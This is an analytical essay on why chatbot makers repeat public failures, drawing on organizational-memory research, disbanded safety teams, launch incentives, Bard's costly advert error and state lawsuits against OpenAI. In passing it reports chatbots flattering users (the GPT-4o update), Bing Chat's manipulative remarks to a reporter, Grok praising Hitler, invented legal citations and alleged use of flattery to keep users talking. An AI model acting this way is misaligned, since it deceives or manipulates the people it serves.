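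Language models still guess, but some do so far more than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and counts how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting they don't know. In its results from October and November 2026, models guessed at between 4% and 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly.

If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, the one that guesses on 59% of the remaining 30 gives about 18 wrong answers, and the one that guesses on 4% of them gives about one.

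Models from the leading companies differ in how often they guess, which suggests that developers can now greatly reduce this form of hallucination and that some have chosen to do so more than others. If hallucination had no remedy, the rates should be about equal. The measure is limited, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. Developers have a reason to tolerate guesses if users prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance, and thumbs-up buttons would reinforce that preference.

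A chatbot that rarely guesses could still give wrong answers about a subject that changes. In a test of seven chatbots that NPR reported in November 2026, 14% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Even if a chatbot maker can't prevent these errors, it could direct everyone who asks about polling places to the official website.

The lack of a fix therefore explains less about the failures of these years than it did in 2022. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o, xAI could delete three lines, and X could block a type of picture. It better explains the failures of Talkie's characters, because a long role-play is hard to judge. But keeping most ten-year-olds out of the role-play is easier, and MiniMax barely tried to do so.

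### What became rarer

News reports now rarely mention bots that save users' messages and repeat them to other people, as Jabberwacky, SimSimi and Bot or Not? did. As far as outsiders can tell, the models behind ChatGPT, Grok and Talkie don't change between updates, so one user can't teach them a slur that other users see an hour later.

Developers abandoned live learning partly because of Tay, which the makers of Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3 both referred to. The technology had also changed. A large language model can hold a conversation without a growing store of users' messages, so developers lost little by giving up live learning.

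Chatbots still learn from the public, but with a delay. OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train GPT-4o, and in June 2025 Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. The delay gives a company time, which Garvan never had with Bot or Not?, to inspect the data and test the result, and this is an improvement if someone tests for the right thing.

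Toxic language has also declined where anyone has measured it consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. GPT-3.5 produced such text 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 did so 0.73% of the time. These are the company's own figures from an automatic test, which can miss other kinds of failure. For example, Bing Chat was running on GPT-4 when it told a reporter that he was unhappily married, and a measure of toxic words would not count that remark.

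Red-teaming and trials before release have spread too, though unevenly. Lee did not mention red-teaming when describing Tay's tests, but Microsoft used it on Bing Chat, and by 2025 OpenAI described internal and outside red-teaming as a normal step for its most advanced models. Many makers of cheap toys and companion apps can now rent or download a capable model without adding these safeguards. The safeguards have become common at companies that had a public failure or feared one, but the number of companies able to launch a chatbot has grown much faster than the use of safeguards.

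### More users and more failures

Chatbots could be getting safer for each user even as the total number of failures rises. If a chatbot has a million users and one in 10,000 of them has a harmful conversation in a given year, there are 100 harmful conversations that year. If it later has 100 million users and better engineering has cut the rate to one in 100,000, there are 1,000, ten times as many. A newspaper reader would think the chatbot had become much worse, although each user's risk is a tenth of what it was.

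Real use has grown even more than that. Jabberwacky's log for one Monday in 2004 recorded 716 visits, or about 5,000 a week if that day was typical. At that rate, a fault that affected one visit in a million would have appeared about once every four years. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week in 2025, the same fault would have appeared at least 500 times a week. A survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found that about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots.

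Growth can therefore explain a rising number of scattered cases, such as a child who finds one cruel character among thousands or a user who gets dangerous advice, but not the failures of GPT-4o, or of Grok in July 2025. Those began suddenly after an update, and Grok must have had about as many users the week before it praised Hitler as it did when it happened.

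## Organizational memory and staff turnover

When a company repeats one of its own failures, people usually suspect that it forgot the first one, or that everyone who remembered it has left. Researchers have studied both possibilities for decades, mostly by looking at factories, chemical plants and rocket launches. Their findings fit some chatbot cases well but barely fit others.

### Where a company keeps its lessons

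The management researchers James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson published the best-known theory of organizational memory in 1991. They defined it as "stored information from an organization's history" that people can apply to present decisions (quoted in Fiedler and Welpe, 2010, *How do organizations remember?*). Walsh and Ungson thought that organizations keep this information in five "retention bins". One is what individuals remember, and another is the culture, meaning the ways of seeing problems that members share. The other three are "transformations" (the procedures that turn inputs into products), "structure" (roles and who answers to whom) and "ecology" (the physical workplace).

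Chatbot makers have used several of these. ActiveBuddy's writers knew from experience how to answer teenagers who swore at SmarterChild, which is individual memory. The board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review new models belongs to structure, and a test that every release has to pass belongs to transformations. A workplace can also hold knowledge. When Microsoft bought SmarterChild's maker in 2006, it left the 36 employees in their old offices, where other Microsoft developers were unlikely to run into them.

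On this theory, a company loses only one person's recollections when someone resigns, and a lesson that is also part of a procedure should survive. The theory had little evidence at first. Fiedler and Welpe point out that Walsh and Ungson did not cite a single quantitative study of organizational memory. Fiedler and Welpe tried to supply one by surveying 122 people at multi-unit companies in German-speaking Europe. Respondents at firms with more standardized procedures reported better organizational memory, and the habit of writing knowledge down statistically accounted for the entire link. However, the respondents were describing their own firms, and people who work in a well-organized company may simply assume that it retains knowledge well.

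Trevor Kletz, a pioneer of safety in the chemical industry, was more pessimistic. According to Macleod, he claimed that organizations have no memory and that valuable experience leaves with the people who move on. Kletz (1993) argued in *Lessons from Disaster* that similar accidents recur in the same company every ten years or so, as staff change jobs. According to *Learning lessons from chemical incidents*, he opens the book by rejecting the idea that industrial accidents happen because nobody knows how to prevent them.

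An interval of about ten years between failures isn't by itself evidence of forgetting, even though Microsoft's Santa and Tay, which failed a little over eight years apart, seem to fit this pattern. If a plant has a one-in-ten chance of a certain accident every year, the accident will happen about once a decade even if nobody leaves or forgets anything. Showing that forgetting is the cause would require evidence that the risk rises as the staff change.

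### Why a lesson stays with one team

One department of a company can also know something that another department doesn't. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) studied 122 attempts to copy a good practice from one part of a company to another, at eight companies including Chevron and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to ways of calculating costs. Szulanski sent questionnaires about each attempt to the unit that had the practice, the unit that was supposed to adopt it, and a third party, and received 271 replies in all.

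Managers usually blamed such difficulties on motivation, citing jealousy between divisions, missing incentives and a dislike of anything "not invented here". Szulanski compared nine possible barriers and found that three barriers other than motivation mattered most. The largest was a lack of *absorptive capacity* (statistical weight 0.53), meaning that the receiving unit didn't already know enough to recognize the value of the new knowledge and use it. The next was *causal ambiguity* (0.34), where nobody can say exactly why a practice works. The third was an "arduous relationship" (0.33), in which the two units are distant and find communication laborious. Lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18 for the receiving unit and 0.05 for the sending unit.

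Causal ambiguity describes Tay well. Peter Lee admitted a "critical oversight" in his post without identifying it, so even a team that wanted to learn from Tay had to guess what to copy or avoid. The complaint about Sydney that got no further than a support agent fits the description of an arduous relationship. A lack of absorptive capacity is a less obvious obstacle between Meta's chatbot researchers and the Galactica team, because the Galactica team understood language models very well, though it may have lacked experience with the public.

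Szulanski's result probably understates the importance of motivation in an AI company. Szulanski studied only firms that had strong incentives to transfer good practices and treated doing so as a priority. Where nearly everyone wants to learn, differences in motivation can't explain much. The study also missed most failed and abandoned transfers, as Szulanski acknowledges, and some of those may have failed because nobody cared. A team hurrying to launch before a rival may be less motivated to learn than a Chevron office that volunteered to improve its accounting.

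### How fast knowledge fades

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple put a number on forgetting in 1990. They studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. Shipyards normally need fewer hours per ship as they gain experience. Argote and colleagues let that experience lose value over time:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the end of month t, and K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier. The quantity q(t) is the yard's output during the month, used as a measure of new experience. The share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next is λ (lambda). If λ is 1, the yard forgets nothing and K is the total of everything it has ever built. If λ is 0.75, a quarter of the old stock disappears every month. Researchers can't observe K, so they look for the value of λ that best explains how productivity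 changed, especially after a yard had slowed down or stopped.

According to kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Argote and colleagues estimated that organizations lose 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, and Peter Thompson later lowered the estimate to between 3% and 6%. Suppose a shipyard has 100 units of knowledge and stops building. At a loss of 25% a month, it has 75 units left after one month and about 56 after two.

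| Monthly loss | λ | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 42 | 18 | 3 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 61 | 38 | 14 |
| 6% | 0.94 | 83 | 69 | 48 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 91 | 83 | 69 |

Under the same formula, even a busy yard can accumulate only so much knowledge. A yard that adds 10 units every month and loses 25% can never have more than 40 units, because at that point it loses as much each month as it gains. At a loss of 3%, the ceiling is about 333. A small change in λ can therefore raise the most a company can retain from four months' worth of experience to nearly three years' worth.

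Even the lower estimates of forgetting may be too high. *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building, and concluded that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero". A yard takes longer to build an unfamiliar ship, and a researcher who doesn't know the yard has switched could mistake the delay for forgetting.

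Researchers have also found forgetting in a business with much simpler products. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* followed 36 pizza shops in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. Their costs fell with experience, but the knowledge faded rapidly. It spread between shops with the same owner but not between shops with different owners, even though all belonged to the same franchise. Competing companies, such as chatbot makers, have even less reason to share what they learn.

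No one seems to have estimated λ for an AI laboratory, and the figures for shipbuilding should not be applied to one, because building a ship takes thousands of small skills that can fade gradually, while "Ask the bot something vile before you release it" is a single instruction that a team either follows or doesn't. The model still allows a rough check. Meta released Galactica 102 days after BlenderBot 3, and even at a loss of 25% a month, the company would have retained 38% of what it had learned. Forgetting at any published rate is too slow to explain that launch, or Grok's failures in May and July 2025.

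### What leaves when people leave

The formula doesn't distinguish between workers who get out of practice and workers who resign. David and Brachet (2011) separated the two in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, using data on ambulance companies. Turnover contributed twice as much to the companies' forgetting as individual skill decay did. This is some of the best evidence for the turnover explanation, although ambulance crews rely unusually heavily on practice and knowledge of the area.

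Results from manufacturing are less clear. Argote and colleagues found that hiring and firing at the shipyards contributed little to changes in productivity. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* describes a study of two aircraft plants whose workers went on strike. Managers took over the production line, and costs rose slightly around the strike but soon returned to normal. The economists concluded that a plant forgets less if its managers understand production.

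Which employees leave a chatbot company may matter more than how many leave. The company could lose half its engineers without losing the reason for a certain test, provided that the person who decides on launches knows it. That knowledge could also be lost when a single executive leaves, even if every engineer stays.

### Learning from failure, and losing interest

Failures should teach more than successes because they make people look for causes. After the space shuttle *Columbia* was destroyed in 2003, a commission went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months, as strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* recounts. Three months before *Columbia*'s last flight, a piece of foam broke off during the launch of another shuttle, *Atlantis*, and damaged a booster. That mission succeeded and NASA kept flying, until a similar piece of foam caused the loss of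 *Columbia*.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) tested the idea on organizations that launch rockets and satellites. Failures in this field are hard to conceal, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Madsen and Desai compared how well each organization's past failures and past successes predicted the outcomes of its later launches. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge faded more slowly. How much they learned depended on the size of the failure and on their previous experience.

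If companies also learn more from large chatbot failures than from small ones, Microsoft should have learned a great deal from Tay and very little from a few complaints on a support forum. That is roughly what happened. But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the usual statistical method for detecting such learning. The paper applied the method to simulated data in which nobody learned anything and still found strong evidence of learning.

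For example, suppose 200 organizations each launch two rockets, and every launch has an even chance of success. About 100 fail the first time, and about 50 of these succeed the second time, so as a group they improve. Of the 100 that succeeded the first time, about 50 fail the second time, so that group gets worse. A researcher who compares each organization with its own record might conclude that organizations learn from failure and become careless after success, even though the results were pure luck. The same paper reports that better methods, applied to data on liver transplants, gave no direct evidence of learning from failure.

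The warning applies to chatbots too. Microsoft's Zo did much better than Tay, but almost any bot would have, so the improvement is weak evidence that Microsoft learned something. Outsiders could see what Microsoft and Scatter Lab had changed, which is stronger evidence that both companies learned.

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argue that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. They studied 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004. After a serious drug error, a firm ran larger clinical trials and published more about the results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*. Then the press and the public lost interest. Without another error, the firm felt safe,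 and new products or lower costs came to seem more urgent.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) presents this as a cycle of learning and forgetting that occurs in every industry, which is a broad conclusion to draw from drug companies. "Forgetting" is also slightly misleading. The firms' scientists presumably still knew how to run a large trial, but the firms had stopped giving safety the same priority, and an archive would not have helped with that. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists turnover and new leaders among the possible reasons, alongside complacency and reorganization, so an organization can lose knowledge and stop prioritizing safety at the same time.

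Microsoft's history between Tay and Bing Chat looks a little like such a cycle. The company was cautious with Zo and in its guidelines for developers, then became more willing to take risks and launched a talkative bot ahead of Google. Unlike the drug companies in the study, however, Microsoft had more safety staff and procedures at the end than at the beginning, so it was better equipped to measure the risk.

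### Lessons that never leave the report

Software companies already write post-mortems to learn from serious outages. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) draws on 13 such reports from companies including GitHub, Slack and Cloudflare, and on interviews with seven engineers and managers. The reports contained 50 lessons. Companies had planned at least one action, such as building a new test, for 29 of the lessons, but the reports listed none for the other 21. Actions for some of those 21 may be recorded elsewhere, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary.

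The interviews suggest why a written lesson can still be lost. One participant said it was unreasonable to expect a team to finish everything it planned after a failure, because the team also had to do the work already on its schedule. Another participant could not tell which of the company's reports concerned his own systems, and thought perhaps one every two or three weeks was worth reading. Companies rarely compared their reports with each other. Many lessons were also so specific to one failure ("we missed some tests") that another team could do little with them.

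Sillito and Pope also describe a team at a large technology company that had just analysed a failure affecting millions of users. The cause was a change to the configuration, the settings that control how a program runs. The team summed up the lesson as "configuration is code", meaning that engineers should test a change of settings as carefully as a change to the program. Over lunch in 2018, the team designed a tool to enforce this across the company. One of the engineers sent the design to management, but five years later nobody had started to build it.

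A chatbot's system prompt is a kind of configuration, and xAI blamed changes to Grok's instructions for its failures in February, May and July 2025. Any of those 2018 engineers could have warned xAI about such changes. They had learned the lesson, written it down and designed a remedy, but their employer had not committed the resources to carry it out, even though everyone involved already knew about the problem.

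### The teams that disappeared

Between 2022 and 2026, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each disbanded at least one group whose job was to think about the harm their AI could do. Many reports described these decisions as a loss of the company's conscience or memory. Checking whether the decisions came before a chatbot failure is a first test of whether they could have caused it.

| Team | What happened to it | Chatbot failure closest in time |
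|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Reduced in October 2022, dissolved in March 2023 | Bing Chat, February 2023 |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Dissolved in September 2022 | BlenderBot 3, August 2022 (Galactica followed in November) |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Broken up in November 2023 | Galactica, a year earlier |
| OpenAI, superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
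| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Dissolved in October 2024 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | Dissolved in February 2026 | GPT-4o update, ten months earlier |

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and only about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Microsoft dissolved the rest of the team a month after Bing Chat's launch, too late to have caused the launch's problems. The earlier reduction could have contributed to them, because it left fewer people to look for problems a month before Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney. But nothing suggests that the team was responsible for reading complaints from trials, and Microsoft still had its Office of Responsible AI.

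Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, which examined the possible harms of new products, a month after BlenderBot 3 and two months before Galactica. Judged by dates alone, this is the best case for the turnover explanation. But the people at Meta who knew most about releasing a language model, Emily Dinan's co-authors and BlenderBot 3's developers, worked in the research division. Nothing indicates that the Responsible Innovation team would have reviewed a research demo such as Galactica. Meta's separate Responsible AI team lasted another year, and most of its members then moved to generative AI work.

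OpenAI's superalignment team, founded in July 2023, worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for such systems, ended that October as its head, Miles Brundage, left. Six months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. Someone from either team might have recognized the danger of training a model on users' approval. But OpenAI overrode the people who tested the update and sensed that something was wrong, so another expert would have helped only if the company had been willing to listen.

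More recent departures at Meta fit Kletz's pattern better. Joelle Pineau, who had defended BlenderBot 3, left in 2025, and Yann LeCun, who had promoted Galactica, announced his departure that November. A year later, when Meta's Muse chatbot was producing explicit role-play, neither was still at the company to explain how the 2022 demos went wrong. However, neither demo had failed because of sexual role-play, so it is hard to say which lesson Pineau or LeCun would have taken with them.

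### People who stayed, and people who were moved

Microsoft's failures with Tay in 2016 and Bing Chat in February 2023 suggest that turnover is not the main cause, since some of the same people were in charge both times. Satya Nadella was chief executive at both launches. Peter Lee, who apologized for Tay, was still a senior research executive when Bing Chat launched, and he had had early access to GPT-4, the model behind it. Kevin Scott, who described Tay as a catalyst for Microsoft's work on safety, joined the company only after Tay failed, so Microsoft had evidently passed the story on to at least one important newcomer.

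Lee's presence at Microsoft doesn't prove that Bing's developers benefited from his experience. He did not run Bing, and there is no record of anyone asking him about long conversations or hostile users. But he was still at the company, so Microsoft could not have lost the lessons of Tay simply because everyone involved had left.

Turnover explains even less at other companies, since Pineau remained at Meta, and Igor Babuschkin and Elon Musk remained at xAI. Scatter Lab is the best evidence that keeping the same people helps, because the leaders who launched Lee Luda also rebuilt it with much more care, though they then launched Zeta.

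Employees can lose access to what their company knows when it reorganizes, even if no one leaves. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. It describes three obstacles: ethics work had to compete with launches, its results were hard to express in the metrics companies use to judge success, and frequent reorganizations cut workers off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. The workers depended on personal relationships to get anything done, and those who raised a problem often took a personal risk.

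Resignation counts don't include the working relationships lost when staff change teams. Suppose a researcher has spent a year persuading a product manager to test a chatbot with hostile users. If the company moves the manager to another product, the researcher has to start again with someone new. Interviews can't show how often such a move leads to a bad launch, and people with frustrating jobs may be more willing to talk about them. But the finding agrees with Szulanski's about distant relationships, and it explains how Microsoft's October 2022 cut could have done damage even though most of those affected stayed with the company.

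Lost organizational memory explains less about these cases than many people assume. It is most plausible for Santa and Tay, because eight years passed between them and no public record shows that anyone connected the two.

### What a test can remember

Companies can depend less on particular people by turning lessons into automatic checks, which run whether or not anyone remembers the reason for them. Programmers do this with *regression tests*. When they fix a fault, they write a test that would have caught it, and run it before every later release. A chatbot company could keep a file of the messages that led to past failures, its own and other companies', and send all of them to each new version. The file might include an instruction to repeat an insult, an offer of pizza in the voice of a child, a question about healthcare, and a fifty-turn argument about who owns Twitter. It would survive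 a change of technology better than most repairs do.

Testing a language model takes more repetition than testing ordinary software, because the same message can produce a different reply each time. If a hateful thread produces a hateful reply once in 200 attempts on average, a single attempt will almost certainly miss it, while 500 attempts have about a 92% chance of producing at least one. A person or another program then has to judge the replies, and a program that checks only for slurs would not have flagged Bing Chat's declaration of love.

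A test also has no effect unless a bad result stops the launch. That requires a *release gate*, a rule that a product can't go out until it has met certain conditions or a named person has accepted the risk in writing. Dinan and colleagues suggested a cap on users, but this was only advice, not a gate. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let test results block a launch, which created a gate, at least on paper.

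A required review can miss the part of the system that matters, or people can bypass it. The reviews that xAI promised for Grok's prompt may not have covered the code that assembled it, and if the former OpenAI insiders are right about India, Microsoft bypassed the joint board. Remembering the rule better would not have helped much in either case, since xAI's promise was recent and Microsoft had helped to create the board.

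People notice problems that no one has yet written a test for, as OpenAI's testers did with the GPT-4o update. A company that replaced those testers with a longer list of old failures would be well prepared for a repeat of 2016 but no better prepared for a new kind of failure. Zo's ban on certain subjects, which Microsoft based on its experience with Tay, had a similar weakness.

Tests need looking after, too. Every check takes time, and one that has passed for five years begins to look unnecessary, especially to a new manager who never saw the failure that prompted it. Haunschild and colleagues describe this false sense of security, and a single engineer can act on it by deleting a file. A short note beside each test, explaining which failure it came from and what the bot said, would at least give the engineer a reason to reconsider.

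## Competition and what a failed launch costs

Executives can remember an earlier failure in detail and launch anyway, because they expect to gain more by being early than they would lose by failing. If they decide this way, better archives and longer-serving staff would change very little.

### The decision rule

In its simplest form, the rule is to launch now if

G > p × C

G is what the company gains by launching now instead of later, p is the probability that the launch fails, and C is what a failure would cost the company. In an invented example, launching three months early wins customers worth $150 million who would otherwise sign up with a rival, but the chatbot has a 30% chance of failing badly, which would cost the company $200 million. The expected cost of failure, p × C, is $60 million. That is less than G, so the company launches. It would still launch if the chance of failure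 were 70%, because the expected cost would be $140 million.

The company should count only the risk that waiting would remove. If three more months of testing would cut the chance of failure from 30% to 10%, launching early adds 20 percentage points of risk, at an expected cost of $40 million. If nobody knows how to fix the fault, the chance stays at 30% however long the company waits, so a delay loses customers without reducing the risk. Under this rule, a company that thought in 2022 that hallucination couldn't be fixed had no reason to wait for a fix, though it could still have limited the harm by admitting fewer users.

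So far C includes only the company's own losses. Suppose a failure also does $800 million of harm to other people, such as users who follow false advice or strangers whom the bot slanders, bringing the total to $1 billion. Launching early then adds $200 million of expected harm (20% of $1 billion), which is more than the $150 million it earns. But the company still launches early because its own expected losses haven't changed. Courts or regulators would have to make it pay for about 69% of the harm to others before waiting became the cheaper choice.

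Competition pushes companies to launch chatbots with less testing, because the customers one company wins are often customers another loses. If two rivals both waited three months, each would probably end up with about the same share of the market, and both would have tested more. But a company that waits alone risks losing customers to its rival. Although the companies are competing for customers, their hurry also gives the public a useful chatbot three months sooner, which may be worth a great deal.

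### ChatGPT, thirteen days after Galactica

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta withdrew its demo of Galactica, which had invented scientific papers. ChatGPT also invented sources. The incidents that Popchanovska and colleagues traced include a New York injury case against an airline and a Utah case, in which lawyers filed briefs citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running despite such errors, and it had become hugely popular within days of its release.

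Part of the difference was what the two companies promised. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and warned at launch that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. Meta had published a similar warning about Galactica, but its chief AI scientist had also told people that the model would generate papers with relevant references.

Galactica had mainly learned to continue scientific text, while OpenAI trained ChatGPT on answers that people had written and on their rankings of its replies. As a result, ChatGPT followed instructions well, declined many offensive requests and was harder to provoke than most earlier bots, but the training gave it no way to look up facts.

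The audience probably mattered at least as much. People shared ChatGPT's programming code and fake television scripts, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. A fake script doesn't need to be true, and a programmer can test code by running it. The lawyers used ChatGPT for a job much like Galactica's and ran into the same fault. They, not OpenAI, had to answer to the court for the false citations, which is a small example of harm that falls on people outside the company.

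Before ChatGPT, a cautious executive could point to Galactica and argue that a bot that invents facts will embarrass its maker within three days. After ChatGPT came out, that fault looked survivable and staying out of the market looked expensive, so the cost of a failed launch (C) seemed to have fallen for every rival and the gain from launching (G) seemed to have risen.

### Google holds LaMDA back, then announces Bard

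Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), but had not opened it to the general public. At a staff meeting in December 2022, a top-rated question was whether this was "a missed opportunity", according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google had similar capabilities. Dean said the company faced more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo described the smaller start-ups as having little to lose.

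Google's answer fits the decision rule well. The two companies had similar technology with the same known fault, but a failure would hurt Google more, because hundreds of millions of people relied on its search engine for correct answers.

About eight weeks later, on 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Microsoft announced the new Bing the next day. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that Google executives had issued a "Code Red" in December to focus the company on AI. Google had not publicly claimed to have solved hallucination in the meantime, and the same people were in charge. Pichai and Dean had explained the risk to their own staff that winter, so they must still have been aware of it. The obvious change was competition, which makes Bard the clearest evidence among these cases that incentives can decide when a company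 launches. Google still showed some caution by starting with selected testers.

In a video advertisement on Google's Twitter account, Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken the first such picture in 2004, according to IOL's *Google’s parent company loses more than $100 billion*. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February. A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" (quoted in B&T's *Alphabet Loses $144 Billion After Bard AI Blunder*). Google had therefore advertised Bard's answers before its outside testers started work. This was not strictly a deployment failure, because Bard wasn't yet open to the public.

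Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed at $99.37 that day, down 7.68% from $107.64. A fall of $8.27 on roughly 12.8 billion shares is a loss of about $106 billion in market value, so the widely reported figure of $100 billion is about right. The 9% drop in many reports was the low point during the day.

It is much less certain that the mistake caused the whole loss. Headlines such as Olson's *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023) and Bove's *A robot’s $100 billion error* (2023) suggest that it did. But Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also mention a company event that "failed to dazzle" and fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. An executive who blamed Microsoft's lead rather than the mistake would hurry instead of checking the next advertisement more carefully. The share price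 can't show which explanation is right, so the loss, the largest linked to any chatbot error, may have encouraged more of the haste that helped cause the error.

In early March, Bard's head told employees that the chatbot was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). Google presumably saw the advantage of promising less, since people forgive a writing partner more readily than a search engine for getting an astronomical fact wrong.

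Competition also changed what Google told other researchers. At a quarterly meeting, Dean announced new limits on publishing research, and staff responded with upbeat emoji. One employee said that OpenAI had been "beating us at our own game". When a company publishes less about its models, rivals have less to copy, but they also can't learn as much when something goes wrong.

### Fines, lost users and share prices

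Alphabet's loss was exceptional. South Korea's data regulator fined the maker of Lee Luda only about $92,900. The loss of users is harder to judge because companies rarely publish how many leave after a failure. MiniMax must have missed out on new users when Apple removed Talkie from its App Store, but xAI released Grok 4 on schedule the day after Grok praised Hitler.

For companies with traded shares, researchers use *event studies*. They estimate how the share price would have moved without the event, given the wider market, and subtract that from the actual movement. The difference is the *abnormal return*, and the sum over several days is the cumulative abnormal return. If similar shares had fallen by 1.5% on the day Alphabet's fell by 7.68%, Alphabet's abnormal return would be about −6.2%.

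Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. The sample covers AI services in general, so it includes failures quite unlike Tay's.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, but it studied only five American firms, so one extreme loss could account for most of the average. For example, the average would be −21% if four firms had lost 5% and the fifth 85%. For the financial industry as a whole, the paper found a loss of 0.13% over three days. It also found a higher risk of bankruptcy at the firms with incidents, but this may be because firms that were already in trouble managed their AI badly.

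News about one AI company also moves its rivals' shares, which can distort the comparison with an industry index. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel raises AMD's share price, an index that includes AMD rises too, and Intel's fall looks larger against that index than it should. The same would apply to Alphabet if investors were moving their money to Microsoft that day.

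Researchers have also studied the gains. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck examined 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 and found an average abnormal return of −0.176% over three days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of about $18 million. In *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, Kurter and Bhatti examined 138 announcements by 53 of Britain's largest listed companies between 2019 and 2023 and found only a marginal effect.

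ChatGPT's release had a clearer effect on other companies' shares. *The Social Risks* (2026) grouped companies by their ratings for environmental, social and governance performance and tracked their shares from the day before the release to ten days after it. The lowest-rated fifth had a cumulative abnormal return of −2.9%, and the highest-rated fifth gained about 1%. Investors may have expected AI to cause more trouble at badly run companies, but the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as their industries.

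A company can't count on a higher share price just for announcing that it will use AI. But most of the companies in the two studies of announcements were not competing to own the leading chatbot, so the results are weak evidence of what Google or OpenAI stood to gain. Event studies also can't measure what failed chatbots cost OpenAI, xAI and Scatter Lab, which had no publicly traded shares at the time.

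### The states sue OpenAI

Lawsuits could raise C considerably. In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven suits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, including claims of wrongful death. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI had "knowingly released GPT-4o prematurely, despite internal warnings" that the model was dangerously sycophantic. If a court accepted this, OpenAI would have to pay for launching early as well as for what the chatbot said.

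In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. That month, 42 state attorneys general were also investigating the company, days after it had filed confidentially to go public (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). A company spokesperson said OpenAI was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing one model after another with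 too little safety testing, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

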